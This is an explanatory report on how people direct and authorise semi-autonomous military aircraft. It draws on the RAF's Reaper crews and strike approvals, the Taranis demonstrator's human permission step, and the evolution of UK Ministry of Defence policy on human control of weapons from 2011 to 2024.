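# Human-machine teaming for semi-autonomous military aircraft: people who direct and authorise but do not fly

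## How people direct an armed aircraft without flying it

A semi-autonomous military aircraft flies itself, with nobody on board or steering from the ground. The person in charge, called a mission operator, gives it a task, limits and an order of priorities, and software works out the route, the tactics and how to use the sensors. People decide whether to use its weapons. Military writers call this arrangement human-machine teaming, because people and machines divide a task so that each does the part it does better. Since 2011, Britain's Ministry of Defence has published its thinking on where uncrewed aircraft might lead, and Britain and the United States now have programmes to field armed aircraft that work this way.

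Most of the human work around an armed aircraft has little to do with flying it. This is easiest to see on a remotely piloted aircraft.

### The Reaper and its crew

The Reaper is a remotely piloted aircraft, which a trained pilot flies from a ground station. The Royal Air Force (RAF) operated it over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2007 until October 2025. It spent most of its time on surveillance but could carry four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. Its successor, Protector, keeps the same three crew posts, according to the RAF's *Aircrew training commences on Protector*.

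The crew worked in a cabin the size of a shipping container, either at RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire or at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. AIN's *Remote Control Is How The British Fly the Armed Reaper UAV* (2014) describes the layout of the Waddington cabin, which a reporter saw in late 2013. The pilot and the sensor operator sat side by side in front of fourteen screens showing engine data, the camera picture, maps and satellite images. The pilot flew the aircraft, captained the crew and pulled the trigger. The sensor operator pointed the camera and, during an attack, the laser that guides the missile. The mission intelligence coordinator, who might belong to the army or the navy, sat at the other end of the cabin with seven more screens and handled intelligence coming in from outside. All three could talk directly to troops on the ground.

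The Reaper crew in Lincolnshire did not handle take-off or landing. The picture from Afghanistan reached them about a second late, enough to make a crosswind landing dangerous, so a separate launch and recovery crew near the runway handled both and handed over the aircraft in between. Antrobus (2020), in *How are Drones Changing Warfare?*, describes pilots in Nevada passing an aircraft in flight over Iraq to pilots in Lincolnshire. A flight typically lasted sixteen hours, and a crew member spent only two spells of two hours at the controls in each shift. Control of a Reaper already changed hands several times a day while the mission continued. The work also took many people, and the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual it has since withdrawn, puts the number at or above that for a crewed aircraft.

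Many of those people worked outside the cabin. A supervisor and other staff sat in an operations room above the hangar floor, where they received further intelligence and could call commanders in Afghanistan or lawyers at the RAF's Air Command headquarters. Imagery analysts studied the video, helped determine the target and passed their findings to whoever had to decide, as Forces News' *The Reaper drone and the analyst* explains. The Ministry of Defence's doctrine on legal support to operations, *JDP 3-46* (2018), describes the lawyers' role as support, and the commander they advise still has to make the decision.

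Yet other people gave permission to attack. On many missions the crew dealt with a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs aircraft onto targets on behalf of the ground commander. The Ministry of Defence's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the US Air Force also applied both countries' approval procedures to any Reaper mission that mixed their people or their aircraft. Air Marshal Greg Bagwell, who signed the memorandum for the RAF, told the campaign group Drone Wars UK that there were in effect two "votes": the Americans had one on what their aircraft could do, and British rules also applied to the British crew.

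### One strike from start to finish

The targeting cycle is the sequence of finding a possible target, identifying it, approving an attack, carrying it out and assessing the result. Thompson's *Cleared hot*, a US Air Force account, follows this sequence closely. It describes American practice, and British officials have declined to discuss in detail how theirs differs, but what RAF crews have said about their own strikes fits the account well. A headquarters vets some targets before the aircraft takes off. In most of the strikes Thompson describes, however, the target turned up during the flight.

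Finding and identifying a target can take far longer than the other steps. *The Distance Paradox*, Lee's study based on ninety interviews with members of the RAF's Reaper community, quotes a pilot who might watch one man for weeks, until the crew knew when he ate, when he drove to the mosque and how he played with his children. Long observation also teaches crews to interpret what they see. A sensor operator told AIN that he had learned to tell an insurgent burying a bomb from a farmer digging a water channel. The rules required crews to presume that any person or place was civilian unless they had clear evidence otherwise, and allowed them to fire only if they expected no civilian casualties.

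Once the crew believes it has a valid target, the pilot tells the controller, who takes the request to the ground commander. The commander works with a targeting specialist, who estimates the harm to people and buildings nearby, and a military lawyer, who checks that the attack would be lawful. If satisfied, the commander asks the first one-star officer (a brigadier general) above him for approval. This may take a few minutes or several hours. After approval, the controller reads the pilot a standard attack briefing, and the pilot tells the sensor operator exactly how the two of them will deliver the weapon.

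The crew follows a script in the last moments before a missile launch. Lee (2019), in *The Distance Paradox*, a lecture with the same title as his study, reproduces one from his book *Reaper Force*. The crew members confirm that they are happy to go on. The controller says "Cleared hot", the pilot acknowledges, somebody counts down from three, and the pilot says "Rifle" and squeezes the trigger. The sensor operator then has to hold the laser on the target until the missile arrives. In July 2016 Lee sat behind a sensor operator who held his breath for the whole half-minute that he was guiding a Hellfire onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike.

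People can still stop an attack at this stage. Before release, the controller can call an abort, and the crew holds fire. After release, the sensor operator can use the laser to steer the missile to ground where it will hurt nobody. The commander of 13 Squadron showed AIN a video in which a Hellfire was already in the air when its target, an insurgent, moved into the next compound. The crew didn't know who else might be inside, so they steered the missile into the open. After a strike, the crew stays overhead to assess the damage, which may mean watching a family recover a body.

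A pilot may refuse to fire even after the controller clears the shot. *Inside Britain's Reaper Force* (Chapa, 2018), a review of Lee's book by an American officer and philosopher, compares the arrangement to two keys in a nuclear silo, since the controller must clear the shot and the pilot must consent to it. One British pilot in the book had every approval he needed to kill an armed man who came out of a compound as friendly troops approached. Small details looked wrong to him, he decided the man was a farmer, and he refused, while the controller told him over the radio that soldiers would die because of it. In another case, a crew watched a sniper team fire on British troops through a hole in a wall and all but begged for clearance. The ground commander refused because the crew lost the positive identification the rules required each time the snipers went back indoors. A British soldier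 was shot before the incident ended.

Mason, in *Reaper Force*, a review of the same book for the RAF's journal, notes that any outside agency watching could also cancel permission to fire at any stage. Lee estimates that crews might fire only once for every five or six times they began to seek authorisation or were called to a possible strike. That suggests the approvals were more than a formality, though the figure covers every reason for not firing. Chapa also points out that Lee asked crews for their most memorable experiences rather than their ordinary days.

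These checks did not guarantee the right decision. On 25 March 2011 an RAF Reaper attacked two pickup trucks in Afghanistan, destroying a large quantity of explosives and killing two insurgents and four civilians. The military investigation found that the crew had followed the procedures and the rules of engagement. The crew had not known that the civilians were there. Adding more approvals does not solve that problem if everyone in the chain relies on the same video.

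### What remains when nobody steers

The pilot of a Reaper both handled the aircraft and, as captain, consented to the shot. Software that can fly a route takes over only the handling. Some of that handling was automated before anyone spoke of autonomous aircraft. Remotely piloted aircraft have for years been able to automatically hold height and speed and, on some types, take off and land.

Someone still has to set the aircraft's task: where to search, for what, until when, and where it must not go. This takes more work without a pilot aboard, because a pilot can adjust a vague instruction during the flight, whereas software needs the limits beforehand in a form it can apply. Someone must also confirm that the software has identified the target correctly and judge what the weapon would do to people nearby, as the law of war requires before any attack. Someone must hold weapon release authority,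 the power under the rules in force to permit a shot. Someone must be able to call off the attack, which after launch requires a weapon that can still change course and a working radio link. After the attack, someone has to work out what the weapon hit and decide whether to attack again.

None of these jobs requires the person to fly the aircraft, but several depend on what the person has seen, and the Reaper cases suggest this could be a problem. The pilot who refused to shoot the farmer knew the legal case for firing but rejected it because of details. A mission operator who receives an alert, a still picture and a request for approval would have the same authority but much less information. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine, a similar problem arises in flying, where a person who monitors an automated control system will be less aware of what the aircraft is doing from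 moment to moment than one who controls it directly.

The same doctrine also contains the best argument on the other side. Flying is hard work, especially alone in a fast jet, and someone who doesn't have to do it has more capacity to make informed decisions. A mission operator who spends that capacity on the target might therefore judge it better than a pilot would. But if a commander uses it to have one person look after six aircraft, giving up the controls may well make those decisions worse.

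### Automated, autonomous and the loop

People use terms such as "automated" and "autonomous" inconsistently, and some disputes about armed aircraft are really about what the words mean. An automated system, such as an autopilot that holds a height, follows rules set in advance, so a person who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system chooses among courses of action to reach a goal, and its individual actions may surprise the people who set the goal.

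Official definitions differ on how much a system must decide for itself to count as autonomous. Under the 2017 doctrine, an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry added that manufacturers often described as autonomous what the British military would call automated. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, published in 2024, instead uses NATO's definition, which requires only that a system decide and act towards desired goals, within defined parameters, on the basis of what it knows and senses. An aircraft that picks its own route around a radar could be automated under the first definition and autonomous under the second. British statements from different years may therefore use "autonomous" in different senses.

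A semi-autonomous aircraft flies and carries out its tasks by itself, while people set the tasks and decide on the use of weapons.

Two further terms describe a person's role in a particular step. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot take the step until they approve it, and "on the loop" if they supervise the machine and it goes ahead unless they stop it. The same person can be on the loop for navigation, glancing at the route now and then, and in the loop for firing, so a reader learns very little from the statement that an aircraft "has a human in the loop" unless it names the step.

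The RAF's strategy also includes a scale with four levels, which it takes from a Ministry of Defence taxonomy of October 2019.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator assistance | Helps with the task | Stays in full control |
| Conditional autonomy | Carries out selected actions, in specified conditions | Selects the actions and supervises |
| Highly autonomous | Operates and makes decisions by itself, in specified conditions | Specifies the conditions |
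| Fully autonomous | Operates and makes decisions by itself, in all conditions | Does not supervise |

The big change is between the second and third levels, where the choice of action passes from the person to the system. Above that, a fully autonomous system also loses the last two restraints, which are supervision and the limits on where and when it may act. The definition of "highly autonomous" does not mention supervision, so it covers both an aircraft that someone watches constantly and one that nobody checks until it lands. A larger gap for this report is that the scale grades a system as a whole, although an armed aircraft's functions can be at different levels at the same time.

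An aircraft might be ordered to look for mobile missile launchers. Its operator draws a box on a map, names the type of target, sets a time limit and forbids the aircraft to cross a certain border. The aircraft plans a route, goes round a storm, points its sensors, inspects a lorry and moves on, without anyone approving these choices. When it detects what looks like a launcher, it sends the operator a picture and a position, then circles. It cannot fire on its own. The operator asks for a view from another angle, notices a house close by, consults a lawyer and refuses to authorise an attack, so the aircraft goes back to searching. It is highly autonomous in flight and search, but has at most conditional autonomy in releasing weapons, because a person selects that action every time.

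British doctrine described much the same mission in 2017. An aircraft would search an area for a particular type of target and report its contacts to a supervisor. If a human then authorised an attack, it would be no different from one by a crewed aircraft, provided that the human believed, on the information available, that it met the law and the rules of engagement. The ministry classed this as increasing automation and reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that it did not expect to see soon. In the example, most of the information available to the human comes from the aircraft, which has already selected what to photograph and what to classify as a lorry and ignore.

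### Who advises, who can veto and who authorises

A person can be "involved" in a decision to fire under at least three arrangements. These are easy to confuse because the person may see the same target on the same screen in all of them.

A person and software can share the decision to fire in several ways. With a human in the loop, the software proposes a target, perhaps with a recommended weapon, and nothing happens until the person approves. With a human on the loop, the software gives notice that it will fire and does so unless someone intervenes. In a third arrangement, the operator only advises. The software uses the operator's opinion as an input, along with the radar returns and the map, and may fire even if the operator objects.

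These arrangements differ in what happens when the person says nothing or says no. If the machine only advises, no weapon is fired when the person says nothing. If the person has a veto, the weapon is fired unless they refuse in time. If the person only advises, the weapon may be fired even when they clearly refuse.

An aircraft's response to silence from its operator matters because radio links fail, and an enemy will try to make them fail. A Reaper that lost its link followed a set procedure, which might have it circle or climb to regain the signal, or fly home. Losing the link prevents an aircraft that needs approval from firing, but it makes an aircraft that can fire unless vetoed more dangerous, because the operator can no longer veto an attack. The 2017 doctrine concluded that someone with legal responsibility would have to maintain some supervision on long and complex missions, so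 an armed system would need a two-way data link, though perhaps not a continuous one.

A supervisor also needs time to use a veto. The Phalanx gun and the land-based system developed from it have automatic modes for shooting down incoming fire, which the ministry justifies on the grounds that a person could not react fast enough. A person sets the mode's parameters in advance. The main human decision is then to switch the mode on within those limits, and a supervisor with a stop button a few seconds before impact adds little to it.

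The people around a Reaper already filled all three roles. The lawyer and the imagery analyst advised. The outside agencies had a veto, since a strike went ahead unless they objected. The controller and the pilot both had to approve it. Designers who replace some of these people with software have to decide which role the software takes and which roles people keep. Software that replaces the analyst leaves human authority unchanged. If software took over the pilot's power to approve a strike and the operator only advised, the operator would become something like the lawyer, able to give an opinion but not to prevent the shot. It would also be hard to name the last person who authorised that particular attack, and under British doctrine that person is one of those who may be legally responsible.

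The Royal Air Force's wording suggests a different arrangement from this last one. Its 2024 strategy, which foresees one person directing a growing number of aircraft, calls remote mission operators "commanders/supervisors" in a footnote. Both words imply authority and not only advice, because a commander gives orders and a supervisor can step in. But "commander" suggests someone whose approval the aircraft must wait for, while "supervisor" could equally describe someone who watches it act and can veto what it does. The footnote does not say which applies when the aircraft is ready to fire.

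## Taranis, Britain's prototype uncrewed combat aircraft

Taranis was an experimental British stealth jet that the arms manufacturer BAE Systems built with the Ministry of Defence. Between 2013 and 2015 it flew itself over a test range in Australia and searched for targets, but it had to wait for a person to approve an attack. BAE did not design it to release weapons, so it could only simulate the attack.

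### Purpose, partners and cost

Taranis began in 2006, mainly to learn how to build stealthy uncrewed aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a doctrine note, the programme would produce a single aircraft. The programme would teach British companies to combine stealth with automation, sensors and command systems, and show possible foreign partners that Britain could build a combat aircraft of this kind. The ministry also wanted evidence to help decide its future mix of crewed and uncrewed jets.

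Christopher Allam, BAE's project director, gave a more military reason in AFCEA's *Cyberjet Prepares For Smart Soaring*, an article written before the company assembled the aircraft. He said the ministry wanted to operate for long periods far behind enemy lines. An aircraft on such a mission may need to limit its transmissions to stay hidden and save bandwidth, which is a reason to let it do more by itself, regardless of any savings on staff.

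BAE led the work and developed the autonomy with QinetiQ, a British defence research company. Rolls-Royce supplied the engine and GE Aviation worked on the vehicle's systems. The aircraft was about the size of a Hawk training jet, which is some twelve metres long. The original contract was worth £124 million, but the cost had reached £185 million by February 2014 and just over £200 million by 2016. In 2011 the ministry put industry's share at about a quarter. Citing a freedom of information reply, Burt (2018) says industry paid half, in *Off the Leash*, a report for Drone Wars UK. If both figures are right, the companies paid for most of the increase.

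The schedule slipped too. Allam had expected flight tests in 2009. When the ministry unveiled the aircraft in July 2010, it expected them in 2011. Taranis first flew on 10 August 2013, for fifteen minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft*. It made several more flights that year, the longest lasting an hour.

### What the aircraft flew by itself

The most detailed public account of the trials is a talk that three BAE staff gave to the Royal Aeronautical Society in May 2016, reported in AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016). Taranis had three flight modes. In automatic mode it followed a series of waypoints, each with instructions such as speed, height and how tightly to turn. The plan for the second flight had 47 waypoints. In autonomous mode it chose its own route inside a box of airspace, and it could enter and leave that mode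 only at points the planners had specified. Manual mode was a backup for bringing the aircraft home if something went wrong. It was never needed, but the test pilots switched it on for ninety seconds to check that the aircraft handled as it had in the simulator.

FlightGlobal's *Taranis developers reveal test flight specifics* reports that the team flew a significant amount of the testing in automatic mode, which Jon Wiggall, BAE's lead flight-test engineer, compared to an airliner's autopilot. Taxiing, take-off and landing needed no pilot input, but they involved little choice. Under the ministry's definitions at the time, much of this was automation. In the same talk, Wiggall said that in autonomous mode the aircraft "thinks for itself", which was true of only a small part of what it did.

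The Taranis ground station held eleven people for one aircraft, compared with three in a Reaper cabin. They were the mission commander, the pilot, one person for the sensors, another for the aircraft's systems, a flight-test engineer, a range safety officer, and five specialists in subjects such as fuel and hydraulics. Several were there only because this was an experiment, so the number is a poor guide to how many people an operational version would have needed.

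### The attack sequence

The sequence in the table comes mainly from Wiggall's description. BAE Systems' leaflet *Taranis*, which predates the first flight, outlines the same plan and adds the programmed flight home.

| Step | What the aircraft did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to the search area | Followed the programmed route | Planned the route before take-off |
| Search | Chose its path inside the box and scanned for targets | Set the box and the description of the target; could order the aircraft home |
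| Report | Judged that an object matched the description and sent a picture | The mission commander checked the picture |
| Wait | Held off until it had an answer | The mission commander approved or refused |
| Attack | Worked out the attack run and simulated the release | Had already given permission |
| Assess | Reported the damage | Decided whether to authorise another attack |
| Return | Followed the programmed route home | Planned the route before take-off |

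Taranis kept a human in the loop for the attack. The aircraft went ahead "if, and only if" the mission commander approved, so it would not attack if the commander refused or the link was lost. The link could be lost even on a quiet test range, because the aircraft could block its own line-of-sight radio link when it manoeuvred. A second attack on the same target needed a new authorisation.

The mission commander had fewer decisions to make than a Reaper crew. The aircraft selected which objects to report, and the commander could reject a wrong match but had no obvious way to notice something the aircraft had missed. Wathall's *The RAF Drones That Could Kill Without Human Approval*, a Forces News report based on a conversation with one of the developers, describes software that filters what it finds and passes on only what it classes as relevant. After approval, the aircraft set up the attack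 itself. None of the public descriptions of Taranis mentions anyone who could steer a weapon away after launch, as a Reaper's sensor operator could, or explains how the commander could call off an approved attack.

Under a principle Allam called "variable autonomy", the operator chose how closely to control the aircraft at different points in the mission. What the commander saw could range from only the transmissions the aircraft had to send to live sensor data with a request for a decision.

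### What the trials tested

Taranis flew itself, and the team gave it areas of the range to search for a target, such as a vehicle or an aircraft shelter. During the search, they inserted "pop-up" threats, such as a surface-to-air missile system, to see whether it would find a way round them. The weapon release was simulated, so there was no real damage for the aircraft to assess.

It is harder to tell how thoroughly BAE tested the permission step. Wiggall explained it with a diagram of a mission, and neither report of his talk gives the number of times the crew completed the full sequence in the air. Even the number of flights is unclear. Shephard Media's *UK sheds light on Taranis* reports that officials could not confirm it at a press briefing in February 2014. The first two phases of testing dealt partly with stealth, as engineers gradually replaced the aircraft's ordinary test probe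 and protruding aerials with flush ones. A third phase ended in August 2015, but the ministry did not authorise the speakers to discuss it.

The public record therefore lacks the figures that would matter most for judging the human role: how often mission commanders refused a target, how often the aircraft proposed a wrong one, and how long the commander had to decide. In its 2011 note, the ministry expected that a complex armed system would need a log of authorisations and decisions so that investigators could reconstruct an attack. Such a log from the Taranis trials would provide most of these figures, but neither BAE nor the ministry has released one.

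The choice of range also limited what the trials could test. BAE flew at Woomera, in South Australia, over an area it had cleared of people. That simplified the safety case, because the team only had to prove that the aircraft would stay inside the area. But it meant that no mission commander had to judge whether a person near the target was a civilian, or what a missile would do to nearby buildings. The trials could show that the aircraft would request permission and wait for a reply, but they offered little evidence on whether a person could make a good decision from the information it sent.

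### Could the permission step be removed?

The Ministry of Defence promised in its unveiling announcement, *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view*, that any such aircraft that entered service would "at all times" be under the control of trained military crews on the ground. It also called Taranis autonomous in the same announcement. The two statements are compatible only if "control" includes setting limits and approving attacks, since nobody would be steering. Allam said that at some points in a mission, "You're merely supervising the system."

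Critics doubted that the promise would last, arguing that an aircraft able to find a target, ask permission and carry out the attack already has everything it needs to attack without asking. Their best evidence came from Clive Marrison, BAE's programme manager, who told the *Daily Express* in 2016 that the rules of engagement would very probably continue to require a human to decide on targets, but that they "could change". Burt, citing other press reports, adds that BAE was working on the assumption that the military might one day require an aircraft able to strike by itself. Wathall also came away from her conversation with the impression that the aircraft needed human approval at the checkpoints but would be able to proceed without it if the law changed. *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a 2016 briefing by the campaign group Article 36, argued that the tests cast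 doubt on British assurances that the country would not develop such weapons.

The ministry had already conceded much of the technical point in a 2011 note. The note described an aircraft that searches an area and attacks with human authorisation, then said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. Wathall reported that international law required human intervention, but the ministry thought such an attack would be legal if the control system properly applied the law of war and the rules of engagement.

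That condition is the main weakness in the critics' case. Before authorising an attack, a mission commander has to distinguish civilians from fighters and weigh the likely harm against the military gain. The ministry thought both tasks would be very difficult for software, and it expected testing and certification to be slow and extremely expensive. Without the permission step, Taranis would have attacked whatever matched a description, with nothing to replace the commander's judgement.

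But some targets need less of that judgement. In the same note, the ministry thought some autonomous operation was probably already achievable where targets were easy to distinguish and little else was around, citing experience with two existing missiles, Brimstone and ALARM. An air-defence site in open country, well behind enemy lines, might well fit that description, and is the sort of target an aircraft like Taranis would be sent to find. The critics' worry is therefore most realistic for the missions that best suited the aircraft.

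After newspapers reported Marrison's remarks, a spokesperson said in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2016) that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing or acquiring them", and that its weapons would always be under human control. The ministry responded similarly to Burt's report two years later, ruling out weapons that operate "entirely without human input", as quoted in The Register's *Yikes. UK military looking into building 'fully autonomous' killer drone tech* (2018). Neither reply addressed whether someone could switch off the permission step in a finished aircraft. The published remarks of BAE's engineers do not explain how the aircraft enforced that step, or whether disabling it would take a new setting or a new design.

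### The Franco-British successor

Taranis was meant to lead to a larger programme. Britain and France agreed in the 2010 Lancaster House treaties to work more closely on defence, and in its 2011 note the ministry saw room to combine Taranis with Neuron, a similar French-led demonstrator. In July 2014 the two governments signed an agreement for a two-year, £120 million feasibility study for a joint Future Combat Air System, according to a joint announcement by BAE and the French aircraft manufacturer Dassault Aviation (2014). Six companies would compare two national designs and work towards a joint one, aiming to have an uncrewed combat aircraft by the 2030s, according to Shephard Media's *FCAS programme feasibility phase launched*.

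Squadron Leader Archie Brown of the ministry's unmanned aircraft team said in FlightGlobal's *Taranis to enter third testing phase* that this aircraft would form part of a mixed force rather than replace crewed jets. The study concentrated on uncrewed aircraft because that was "the area we understand the least". It also covered ethics, and Paddy Bourne, BAE's chief engineer on Taranis, called keeping a "man-in-the-loop" an important aspect of it.

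At the 2016 Farnborough air show, BAE used a simulation to show visitors how the human role might work in a war. An uncrewed aircraft refuels from a crewed tanker, stops transmitting and finds some missile sites. It checks their positions against data received earlier from a radar aircraft, then contacts the ground again so that the mission commander can review the target and authorise a strike. The strike clears the way for crewed Typhoon fighters with heavier weapons. BAE had not settled who would be in charge throughout. Drew Steele, who presented the display, said the leader of the Typhoons might take control of the uncrewed aircraft, which would give the decision to someone who was also flying a fighter. AIN thought anything like this was probably another fifteen years away.

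In March 2016 David Cameron and François Hollande announced a joint investment of about £1.5 billion in a prototype combat drone (Defense News, *France, UK to Invest £1.5 Billion in Combat Drone*, 2016). That December officials signed an agreement for two full-size demonstrators by 2025, with work due to start in late 2017 (Shephard Media, *FCAS demonstrator phase to start in 2017*). There is no public evidence that either was built. France announced a new fighter project with Germany in 2017, and Britain launched its own, Tempest, in 2018.

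Public news of Taranis itself dwindled. In 2016 BAE's engineers said a fourth phase of flights was possible, and AIN reported that the programme would probably cost another £40 million. But Burt's account from late 2018 still lists only three phases.

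## British policy on human control of weapons since 2011

The Ministry of Defence has said since 2011 that people will control its weapons, but it has changed what they must do to control them. In 2011 it had no plans for weapons that worked without human intervention in the chain of command. Since 2022 it has accepted that a person can control some weapons by setting their limits in advance, without watching or approving the shot. It has also changed its definition of an autonomous system, which affects how much its promises rule out.

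### The 2011 note and the 2017 manual

The Ministry of Defence wrote its 2011 note on uncrewed aircraft to start a debate, and warned readers that the contributors had not reached a consensus. The ministry stated that it currently had no intention of developing systems that would operate without "human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". An officer who ordered a mission and took no further part would satisfy the literal wording, but the note predicted more involvement in practice. Apart from some niche tasks, it said, people would have to step in at key stages of any armed mission until artificial intelligence arrived, which most estimates at the time put five to fifteen years away, between 2016 and 2026.

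The paper also said that automatic defences were already eroding the role of the human in the loop, which until then had been a legal requirement. It called for Britain to decide quickly what machine behaviour it would accept, and said that it might already be too late.

In its 2017 manual, the Ministry of Defence made a much firmer promise that its weapons would always be under human control, as an "absolute guarantee" of oversight, authority and accountability. The manual described a person authorising an attack by an aircraft. But the promise also covered automatic guns such as Phalanx, for which human control meant only setting the limits beforehand.

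The manual also repeated the assurance that officials had given about Taranis, that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. This ruled out only systems that nobody could build, because the ministry did not count a system as autonomous unless it could understand a commander's intent. The 2011 note, which used the same definition, explained that an autonomous aircraft would in effect be self-aware and would understand a situation as well as a human does. On that basis the ministry concluded that no aircraft in service or development anywhere was autonomous.

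### One aircraft under two definitions

Suppose the aircraft imagined earlier, which searches for mobile missile launchers, can now attack without its operator's approval. It is still restricted to the same area, target type and time limit, but it fires when it finds a match.

Under the 2017 definition this aircraft is probably only automated. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored description, but it does not understand why the commander wants the launchers destroyed. It would still attack if the enemy had just surrendered. The ministry could have built it without breaking its promise on fully autonomous weapons. The aircraft would be harder to reconcile with the promise of human control, but the ministry might have pointed to the operator who set the limits, as it did with its guns.

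The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system by what it does. Once activated, such a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to a directive that Watts quoted to a House of Lords inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. The imagined aircraft meets this definition, but it would not if its designers restored the request for permission, because an operator would then intervene before each attack.

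An inspector could check whether an aircraft fires without approval, but there is no agreed test for whether software understands intent. This has become a practical problem since 2017 because AI models can now turn an order in ordinary language into a plan. A manufacturer and a critic could look at the same program and disagree about whether it is the kind of system Britain has renounced.

The American definition has a different drawback. It covers weapons that most governments want to keep, such as Phalanx, which selects and fires at incoming missiles without further human intervention. It also puts an aircraft that searches for targets for ten minutes over empty sea in the same class as one that searches for two days over a city. A government that based a ban on this definition would need exceptions or a further rule about how much control is enough. The United States has not banned such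 weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that Watts considers ambiguous and possibly elastic.

### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

Current British policy centres on "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence's policy statement on AI across defence, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires this for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can supervise the weapon in real time or exercise control by setting its operational parameters. The ministry thinks that insisting on real-time supervision could needlessly limit what a weapon can do. It gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which may need defences that detect the threat and open fire faster than a human could react.

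The 2022 policy brought the definition closer to what a weapon does, but loosened the requirement for control. The ministry repeated that Britain would not develop fully autonomous weapons, but the weapons it now called unacceptable were those that identify, select and attack targets without the right human involvement. The definition no longer depended on whether a weapon could understand intent. An aircraft that fires without first requesting approval, which the 2017 definition had probably missed, is now clearly among the weapons that need human involvement. The ministry may build one only if setting an area, a target type and a time limit is enough involvement for the context. The policy includes no test for deciding this, only a commitment to decide case by case.

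In July 2022 the Ministry of Defence's advisers on AI ethics discussed the "subtle change of focus" to the new phrase, according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022). They thought "bounded autonomy", meaning firm limits on what a system may do, would be a key safeguard for systems that adapt. The panel included specialists in military ethics and international law, as well as a co-founder of the campaign group Article 36. But the ministry had not involved the panel in making its policy on autonomous weapons, as an annex to the policy acknowledges.

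In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the policy's recognition that there was a line machines should not cross, but complained that the government had given no detail about where it lay. A member of the House of Lords asked how officers would know which weapons and uses were acceptable. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, replied in September 2022 that officials and military colleagues were exploring processes for putting the policy into effect, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022).

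Research sponsored by the ministry suggests why a general answer was slow to come. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a NATO research meeting paper that does not represent the ministry's views, notes that the kind of human involvement and the reason for it vary with the system and its use. A person might be there to catch a sensor error on one system and to judge the risk to civilians on another, tasks that require different information at different times.

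### The rules on dependable AI

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued more detailed rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, known as JSP 936. The rules apply to everyone in the department who develops or uses AI, and separate what they must do from what they should do. They also add a standard to the 2022 phrase by requiring human involvement to achieve "meaningful human control" over the operation and effects of an autonomous system.

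JSP 936 changed the definition again. It repeats the 2017 text almost word for word, but an autonomous system now only has to be able to act on "high-level goal-setting provided by human operators", rather than understand higher-level intent. This small change means that existing technology could meet the definition. Our aircraft, which receives a goal and chooses its own route, search pattern and target, now counts as autonomous.

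The ministry does not forbid such a system, but JSP 936 requires the team building it to state where a person exercises control and who is accountable in every context in which the forces may use it, and to reconsider this if the context changes. The team must also define the operating conditions and limit the system's behaviour, through measures such as restrictions on area, time or function. If the system has several levels of autonomy, the team must assess how each level affects people. Had this rule existed for Taranis, BAE would have had to assess a mode without the permission step separately from the mode with it. Anyone who finds a system in use behaving outside its acceptable bounds must take it out of service until the right level of management has reviewed it.

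The level of risk determines who approves the project. Projects with the two highest ratings go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Weapons get special attention. The rating is based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A team that is too confident in its safeguards will therefore underrate the risk and send its project to too low a level for approval.

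JSP 936 has other weaknesses. In a cover note, the ministry described the rules as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the tools for meeting them were still in development. Teams that cannot comply may tailor the requirements and manage the extra risk. The ministry also declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. It thought a team was much more likely to eventually find a responsible way to deliver any given concept than to find that none existed.

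| Document | The ministry's commitment | What a person must do when a weapon fires |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 note | No current plans to remove people from the weapon chain of command | Intervene somewhere in the chain, and in practice at key stages of most armed missions |
| 2017 manual | Weapons always under human control; no fully autonomous weapons | Authorise the attack, or set the limits of an automatic defensive mode beforehand |
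| 2022 policy | Context-appropriate human involvement | Supervise in real time, or set the limits beforehand, depending on the context |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Meaningful human control through that involvement | As in 2022, with a written account of where control lies and who is accountable |

None of these documents requires a person to approve every shot by every weapon. In 2017 the ministry said it set limits in advance for a few defensive systems. By 2022 it recognised this as a way to control any weapon, if the context allowed.

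### Who meets the legal duties when nobody pilots

An attack must also be lawful, whatever the policy. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Britain ratified in 1998. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

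These duties fall on the people who plan and decide on attacks, not on the aircraft. In the 2011 note, the ministry's lawyers accepted remotely piloted aircraft because their pilots could go through the same process as pilots in a cockpit, but they wanted proof that a pilot could make a reasoned judgement from the data that reached the ground. The 2017 manual applied this requirement to weapon reviews, the legal checks that Article 36 of the protocol requires for every new weapon. The reviewing lawyers need to know what the crew can see and what the system leaves out.

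If an aircraft needs approval to fire, the mission operator and the commander take over the pilot's legal duties. They need enough information and time to carry out those duties.

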